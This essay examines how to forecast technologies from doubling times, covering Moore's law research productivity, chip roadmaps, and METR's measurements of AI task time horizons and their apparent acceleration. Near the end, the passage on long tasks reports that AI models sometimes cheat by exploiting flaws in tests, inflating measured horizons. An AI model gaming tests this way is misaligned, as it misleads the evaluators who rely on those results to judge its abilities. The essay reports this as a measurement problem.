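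Lafond and colleagues accept that firms learn by producing, but say that nobody has established how much of the general link between production and cost is causal. That seems fair. A good test would be a case where demand for a product rose sharply for reasons unrelated to its price, as demand for weapons does in a war. Until there is enough such evidence, a learning rate is a reasonable basis for forecasting costs if production continues as before, but a weak one for promising what a subsidy will achieve.

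### Research effort behind Moore's law

Research is another input that can keep a trend going. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much of it various kinds of progress required. They defined research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the pay of a highly educated worker. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology doubling at regular intervals forever, and twice as many researchers would halve the doubling time.

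Chipmaking has needed more and more research to sustain the same growth rate. Bloom and colleagues took the growth in transistors per chip as a constant 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, a doubling every two years, and added up the research spending of about 40 chipmakers and equipment manufacturers. Research effort rose 18-fold with no increase in the growth rate, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year.

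They found declines in most other fields too. The figures here come from the 2017 version of their paper.

| What improved | Period | Research effort | Research productivity, yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18 times higher | −6.8% |
| US corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23 times | −9.9% |
| US wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6 times | −6.1% |
| US cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11 times | −3.4% |
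| Number of new drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9 times | −3.5% |
| Years of life saved from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 times | −7.2% |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 times | −5.1% |

The crop figures count only research on seeds. When Bloom and colleagues included research on pesticides and other crop protection, they found that research productivity for cotton rose by 1.3% a year. Cancer research also became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive afterwards, so ideas in a field may get easier to find before they get harder. Research productivity fell at more than 85% of the companies sampled. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund found a similar pattern outside the United States.

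Chips might seem to be a field where ideas are running out unusually fast, but Bloom and colleagues argue the opposite. In their model,

growth rate = constant × researchers / A^β

where A is the level of the technology and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. They estimated β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. Each doubling of transistors per chip therefore makes the next percentage gain only 15% harder, while doubling the productivity of the economy makes it more than ten times harder. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because chips went through so many doublings.

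In the model, if the number of researchers stopped growing, each doubling would take 15% longer than the one before, and the next ten doublings would take about 43 years instead of 20. If research effort grew at half its old rate, the doubling time would lengthen from two years to about 2.6 after a decade and 3 after two decades, and would eventually approach 4. Similarly, under Wright's law, halving the growth rate of production eventually doubles the time it takes for the cost to halve.

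### Counting ideas and researchers

The 18-fold estimate depends heavily on whose spending counts. When Bloom and colleagues included only the share of each firm's research that matched its share of semiconductor patents, the increase was 8-fold. A broader count gave 26-fold. Intel's research alone grew 347-fold, but the company was tiny in 1971. A January 2017 draft of the paper put the increase at more than 75-fold. All of these estimates show a large increase, but they differ too much for a forecaster to rely on the exact number.

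Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, raise a more basic objection to how Bloom and colleagues measure ideas. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea about chips raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, researchers became about 64,000 times more productive between 1971 and 2014, because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster by 2014. They also point out that Bloom and colleagues are inconsistent, counting percentage gains for crop yields, which grew by a roughly constant amount each year, but years gained for life expectancy.

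Guzey and colleagues then looked for assumptions that would eliminate the 18-fold rise. They started from the narrower 8-fold estimate and supposed that half of the semiconductor research was for things like solar cells and sensors, which leaves a 4-fold rise. If talented engineers had also moved into software, and the remaining researchers each produced a quarter as many ideas, there would be no rise. These adjustments are guesses, and Guzey and colleagues themselves find it implausible that the effort needed stayed constant.

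In a reply printed with the essay, Bloom and colleagues agreed that ideas have no natural unit and said they were mainly asking whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They asked whether anyone believes that the number of equally good researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. Their reply answers the first objection for someone forecasting a doubling time, because a forecast of percentage growth depends on how much research a given percentage gain requires, however one defines an idea. The objections about measuring researchers are more serious, because they affect how far the trend would slow if research stopped growing.

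Guzey and colleagues also argue persuasively that the figure for the whole economy is a poor guide to how many ideas people are having. It uses total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more workers and capital don't explain, and this can fall even during rapid technical progress. In the United States it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose 38-fold.

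In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) measured ideas separately from growth by following American firms' patents for 45 years. Patents per unit of research rose, and the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady, but the growth that patents didn't account for declined. An essay in Asterisk similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Patents vary enormously in value, so a rising count doesn't prove that researchers are finding as many important ideas as before. But if Fort and colleagues are right, some of the apparent decline in research productivity has causes outside research, and more research alone wouldn't reverse that part.

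### Moore's law as a schedule

Chipmakers also knew about Moore's law and tried to keep up with it. *The real cost of sequencing* notes that the industry used it to plan research and development, and Bloom and colleagues write that research programmes often treated the next doubling as a target. In the 1990s American chipmakers began publishing joint roadmaps listing the technology that future generations of chips would need, and when. An international version continued until 2016.

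A shared schedule is useful because no company makes a new generation of chips alone. A chipmaker needs new machines, materials and design software from many suppliers, who have to start work years in advance. If they all expect the next generation in two years, each has a good reason to be ready then, because a supplier who finishes early has no customers yet and one who finishes late loses them to a rival.

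This would help explain why the rate was so steady while the effort behind it grew so much. If firms spend whatever they need to meet a date, harder problems raise spending instead of delaying the chip. The rise in research effort would then be partly a result of the schedule. Factories also became more expensive. By Rock's law, another industry rule of thumb, the cost of building one doubles about every four years, which is a 32-fold increase in twenty years.

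But the schedule can't be the whole explanation. Components per chip were doubling every year long before the joint roadmaps, and the doubling time later lengthened for technical reasons. The bursts and pauses that Burg and Ausubel found in chip density are less regular than a schedule would produce. Chipmakers badly wanted clock speeds to keep rising and transistors to keep getting cheaper, but both trends stopped. A schedule can get companies to invest at the same time, but only while there is a solution they can afford.

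### Adding the condition to a forecast

A forecast based on a doubling time should say which inputs have to keep growing. For chips it might be that transistor counts will double every two years if research effort keeps growing by about 7% a year. If the growth of the input changes from g to g′, the doubling time D will eventually become

D′ = D × g / g′

The forecaster can then ask how long the input can keep growing. Research effort that grows by 7% a year is about eight times larger after thirty years. If the economy grows by 3% a year in that time, the industry's research will take up about three times as large a share of it. A rich industry might manage that once, but not indefinitely. Solar production has less room to grow, because at its historical rate cumulative production would increase a thousandfold in 22 years, and manufacturers would run out of buyers long before then. The same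 question applies to artificial intelligence, where companies have rapidly increased their spending and computing power.

Watching the inputs can also give early warning of a slowdown. In the solar example, if production growth halved, the change would show up in sales figures within a year or two, but most of the slowdown would take about a decade to reach the cost trend. For most of that decade, a forecaster who looked only at costs would predict dates that were too early.

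## Doubling times measured in AI

The length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every 197 days measured since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. METR (2026) published all three figures in one table in January, and they differ mainly in the starting year. If the slowest rate continues, AI will be able to do about half of month-long programming tasks by mid-2028, or by early 2027 at the fastest rate. A forecaster has to choose which rate to extend and decide whether the doubling time itself is getting shorter.

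### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its measure, the task time horizon, in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR first measures how long each task takes people by paying skilled programmers and specialists in machine learning or cybersecurity to do it as fast as they can, with the same instructions the AI will get. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. The suite used since January 2026 has 228 tasks, and a program can check the result of each one.

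Each AI model then tries every task, usually six times. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, METR fits the curve

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

where α is higher for more capable models and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is

h = 2^(α/β)

With an α of 6 and a β of 1, for example, the horizon is 64 minutes. The same model would succeed 73% of the time on 32-minute tasks and 27% on tasks of just over two hours.

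Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR estimates the horizons without using the release dates, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new employee unfamiliar with the project could do in that time. AI usually finishes much faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that AI can do every two-hour job. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

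### Three rates in one table

The table gives the doubling time in days, with METR's 95% ranges where it published them. The last column projects forward at each new rate from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one working month (167 hours) takes five more doublings.

| Models released since | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) | Month-long tasks at the new rate |
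|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 197 | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | February 2027 |

The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the new figure for the whole period combines results from both suites.

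METR calculates its ranges by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the attempts. The ranges show how much the result depends on which tasks were in the suite, but they don't allow for the lasting random shocks that Farmer and Lafond found in other technologies. A forecast of a future horizon therefore needs a wider range than these figures suggest.

In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had overstated recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, according to its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the fastest rate, so the correction is too small to show which rate is right.

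Most later estimates are near four months, close to the rate since 2023. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* METR published its next big update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

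### Noise, a change of rate, or shorter and shorter doublings

The simplest reading is that the doubling time has always been about 197 days and that AI has recently had a run of faster-than-average years, as is common in other technologies. METR has said that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look like acceleration.

The second reading is that the rate rose around 2024 and has been steady since. Developers began to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program rewards correct answers. This works well for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. If moving computing power to this training caused the faster growth, the rate could fall again once developers have little computing power left to move.

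The third reading is that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes D and each later one is shorter by a fraction s, then n doublings take

D × (1 − (1 − s)^n) / s

With D at four months and s at 0.1, ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40.

| Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 11 months |
| 5 | 20 months | 16 months |
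| 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | 80 months | 35 months |

As n grows, the total approaches D/s, which is 40 months here. At that point the constant trend would have completed ten doublings and the accelerating trend infinitely many. The accelerating trend therefore has to break down before it reaches its limit, as does the one that Nagy and colleagues fitted to computing.

The result also depends heavily on s, which is hard to estimate. Ten doublings take 32 months if s is 0.05 and 21 months if it is 0.15. The present level of AI has little effect. With an s of 0.1, even a system with a one-second horizon would pass every possible target within 40 months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the model's assumptions. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the blogger titotal, makes a similar objection to the AI 2027 forecasts.

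Supporters of the third reading, including the AI Futures Project, have two main arguments. One is that AI speeds up the research that improves AI. The other is that people can work on projects of almost any length, so if AI ever matches them at every length, its horizon will be infinite, which growth with a constant doubling time could never reach.

Both arguments may be right, but neither shows that doublings are getting shorter now. The horizon could grow at a steady rate until AI can manage year-long projects, and then rise sharply. Faster research might also only make up for ideas becoming harder to find, as the growing research effort did in chipmaking.

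### Attempts to tell the readings apart

METR fitted three curves to data from models released up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity on a specific date). The hyperbola's poor fit is limited evidence against shortening doubling times. In the simplest hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before (an s of 0.5), so milder acceleration is still possible. The data also end before the release of most of the models that suggest acceleration.

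METR also rejected an S-curve, because it had seen no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which proposes a competing explanation of METR's data, notes that METR's exponential line has an R² of 0.98, meaning it accounts for 98% of the variation. As with the technologies Magee and colleagues measured, a close fit doesn't rule out lasting shocks or a change of rate.

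A better test uses models released after METR first suggested, in March 2025, that progress might have sped up. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes. Nine months of growth at the old rate would have brought the leading horizon to about 157 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes, and even the bottom of its 95% range, 170 minutes, was above that projection. The rise from 60 to 320 minutes implies a doubling every 113 days. The test is weak because it compares only two models, but the result is evidence against the first reading.

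Nguyen and Fithian found a reason to doubt part of the speed-up. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data instead, difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

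OpenAI's GPT-4o had a horizon of about five minutes in May 2024. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour. The leading models therefore crossed most of the easy stretch during the period used to calculate the 89-day rate, which probably makes that rate too fast. But the easy stretch can't explain the growth after February 2025, when the leading models' horizons were already above 30 minutes.

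A separate measure also points to a change around 2024. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from roughly 8 before. Naam, the technology writer who doubts METR's charts, says that five points have corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that conversion, the doubling time fell from about seven and a half months to four, close to METR's own figures for the two periods.

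The index has risen fairly steadily since then, as expected under the second reading. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives Epoch's rate as 14 points a year since late 2024, and the rate for OpenAI's version of the index as 16.4 since August 2025. If each doubling were 10% shorter than the last and the first took four months, the rate would rise by about 37% in a year. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher than Epoch's, and the two versions may not be exactly comparable.

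### A second acceleration at Anthropic?

The best evidence for continuing acceleration is METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's version of the index.

The same data points can support different forecasts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi grants that the public models alone fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with the same rate of progress before and after. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post, redraws METR's graph with both a jump and a rate 1.63 times as fast, and finds that this also fits quite well. How much of the gain is a jump and how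 much is a faster rate matters most for distant dates, since a jump only shifts the timeline.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed key data from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. When a company starts behind, its models can improve faster than the industry's best models, but only for a while.

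The verdict on a superexponential forecast can change quickly. AI 2027's forecast put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, one reader called GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against it and doubted that any model would be eight times better that year. But Naam gives the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as four hours in early 2026. METR had changed its tasks in between, so the two models' figures aren't strictly comparable, but the forecast was probably early by months, not years.

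For now, the second reading fits the public data best. A forecaster could reasonably use a doubling time of about four months for benchmark-like programming tasks, and give some weight to a shorter one because of Anthropic's results. New data will be slow to distinguish a constant doubling time from a shortening one. With D at four months and s at 0.1, the shortening trend is only about one doubling ahead after 16 months, while the 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 covers two doublings.

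### Long tasks, reliability and cheating

METR's task suite has become too easy for the best models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, just as the leading models were reaching that level.

Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks with few or no successful ones. No version of the analysis changed the doubling time by 10% or more. But if METR's timings were all too high or too low by as much as individual people's times typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, that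 error would shift every predicted date by nearly five months.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR used better programmers for the harder tasks, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary professional, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the published one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data.

The horizon also depends on the required success rate. GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 was 137 minutes at a 50% success rate but 25 minutes at 80%. The gap is about two and a half doublings, so if each doubling takes four months, AI would need about ten more months to complete 137-minute tasks 80% of the time. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates on its tasks.

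They may not do so in ordinary work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often AI agents completed the real tasks of OpenAI's researchers without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the two rates in each month gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16.

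That calculation is rough. It uses two points for each month and extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group. The kinds of task researchers gave the agents may also have changed. Still, Naam adjusts for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools and also gets an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, with about 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are more than 30 times higher. AI may therefore be getting much better at completing long tasks some of the time, while its reliability improves more slowly.

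Some recent measurements are almost useless because AI models sometimes cheat, passing a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. METR's time-horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 were 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored such attempts. The highest is about 25 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. A forecaster could therefore use this model to support almost any of the three readings by choosing a scoring rule.

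Some work also has no result that a program can check. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Epoch found a similar gap when it gave six models its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

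### Other AI trends

The inputs to AI and the price of using it have their own doubling times. Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4–5x per Year* (2024) measures how many calculations developers use to train their leading models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much less computing a model needs to reach the same performance as methods improve. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) tracks the price of answers of a given quality.

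| Measure | Period | Doubling or halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, METR's tasks | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| 50% horizon without written reasoning | Since 2019 | About a year |
| Computing used to train leading models | 2010–2024 | 5 to 6 months |
| Computing needed for the same performance | 2012–2023 | About 8 months |
| Price of the same performance | To early 2025 | 1 to 4 months |

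Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. The typical fall was 50-fold a year over the whole period, but 200-fold a year using only data from 2024 onwards. As with METR's horizons, the later starting date gives the faster rate. Part of the reason is that a price can only be tracked once a model reaches the required performance. A new model is often expensive, and competitors soon find cheaper ways to match it.

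Most recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the source of the second row, uses 43 benchmarks to measure what they can do without this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of only about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The tasks differ from METR's, but the gap between the two results suggests that written reasoning and tool use account for much of the faster growth METR found.

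Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's figures for it barely improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, then improved sharply, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. METR's horizons rose steeply over the same period, so those gains must have come mostly from later stages of training. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the pattern in OpenAI's figures is partly an artefact of how they were measured.

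Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially, because no scale measures ability in equal steps. Unlike a degree of temperature, a point on a benchmark doesn't always mean the same amount of increase. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is an example, since equal multiples of human time there aren't equal steps in difficulty. This is a good objection to claims about intelligence in general, but it matters less for predicting when AI will complete a particular kind of day-long task, because hours are then the right unit.

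### How much comes from computing power and spending?

Growth in computing power accounts for a large part of these trends. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms produced 46% of the growth in time horizons and more computing produced the rest. Assume those shares are right, the horizon doubles every 131 days, and algorithms keep improving at the same rate. If computing grew half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the doubling time would rise to about 180 days. If computing stopped growing, it would rise to about 285 days.

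Even those figures may be too optimistic, since researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. Progress in algorithms also depends on research labour. The same paper estimates that the labour going into AI research has been doubling about every ten months, a rate that can't continue for long.

Spending may explain some of the recent acceleration too. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of it. METR, which saw internal data that the economists didn't, partly disagrees. It is confident that Anthropic's computing power didn't grow faster than before, and it attributes most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research.

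The cost of training limits how long this can continue. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a cost of $1 billion would grow to $80 billion in five years and about $1.1 trillion in eight. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion. A forecast for the 2030s has to assume much cheaper computing, much faster improvement in algorithms, or a longer doubling time.
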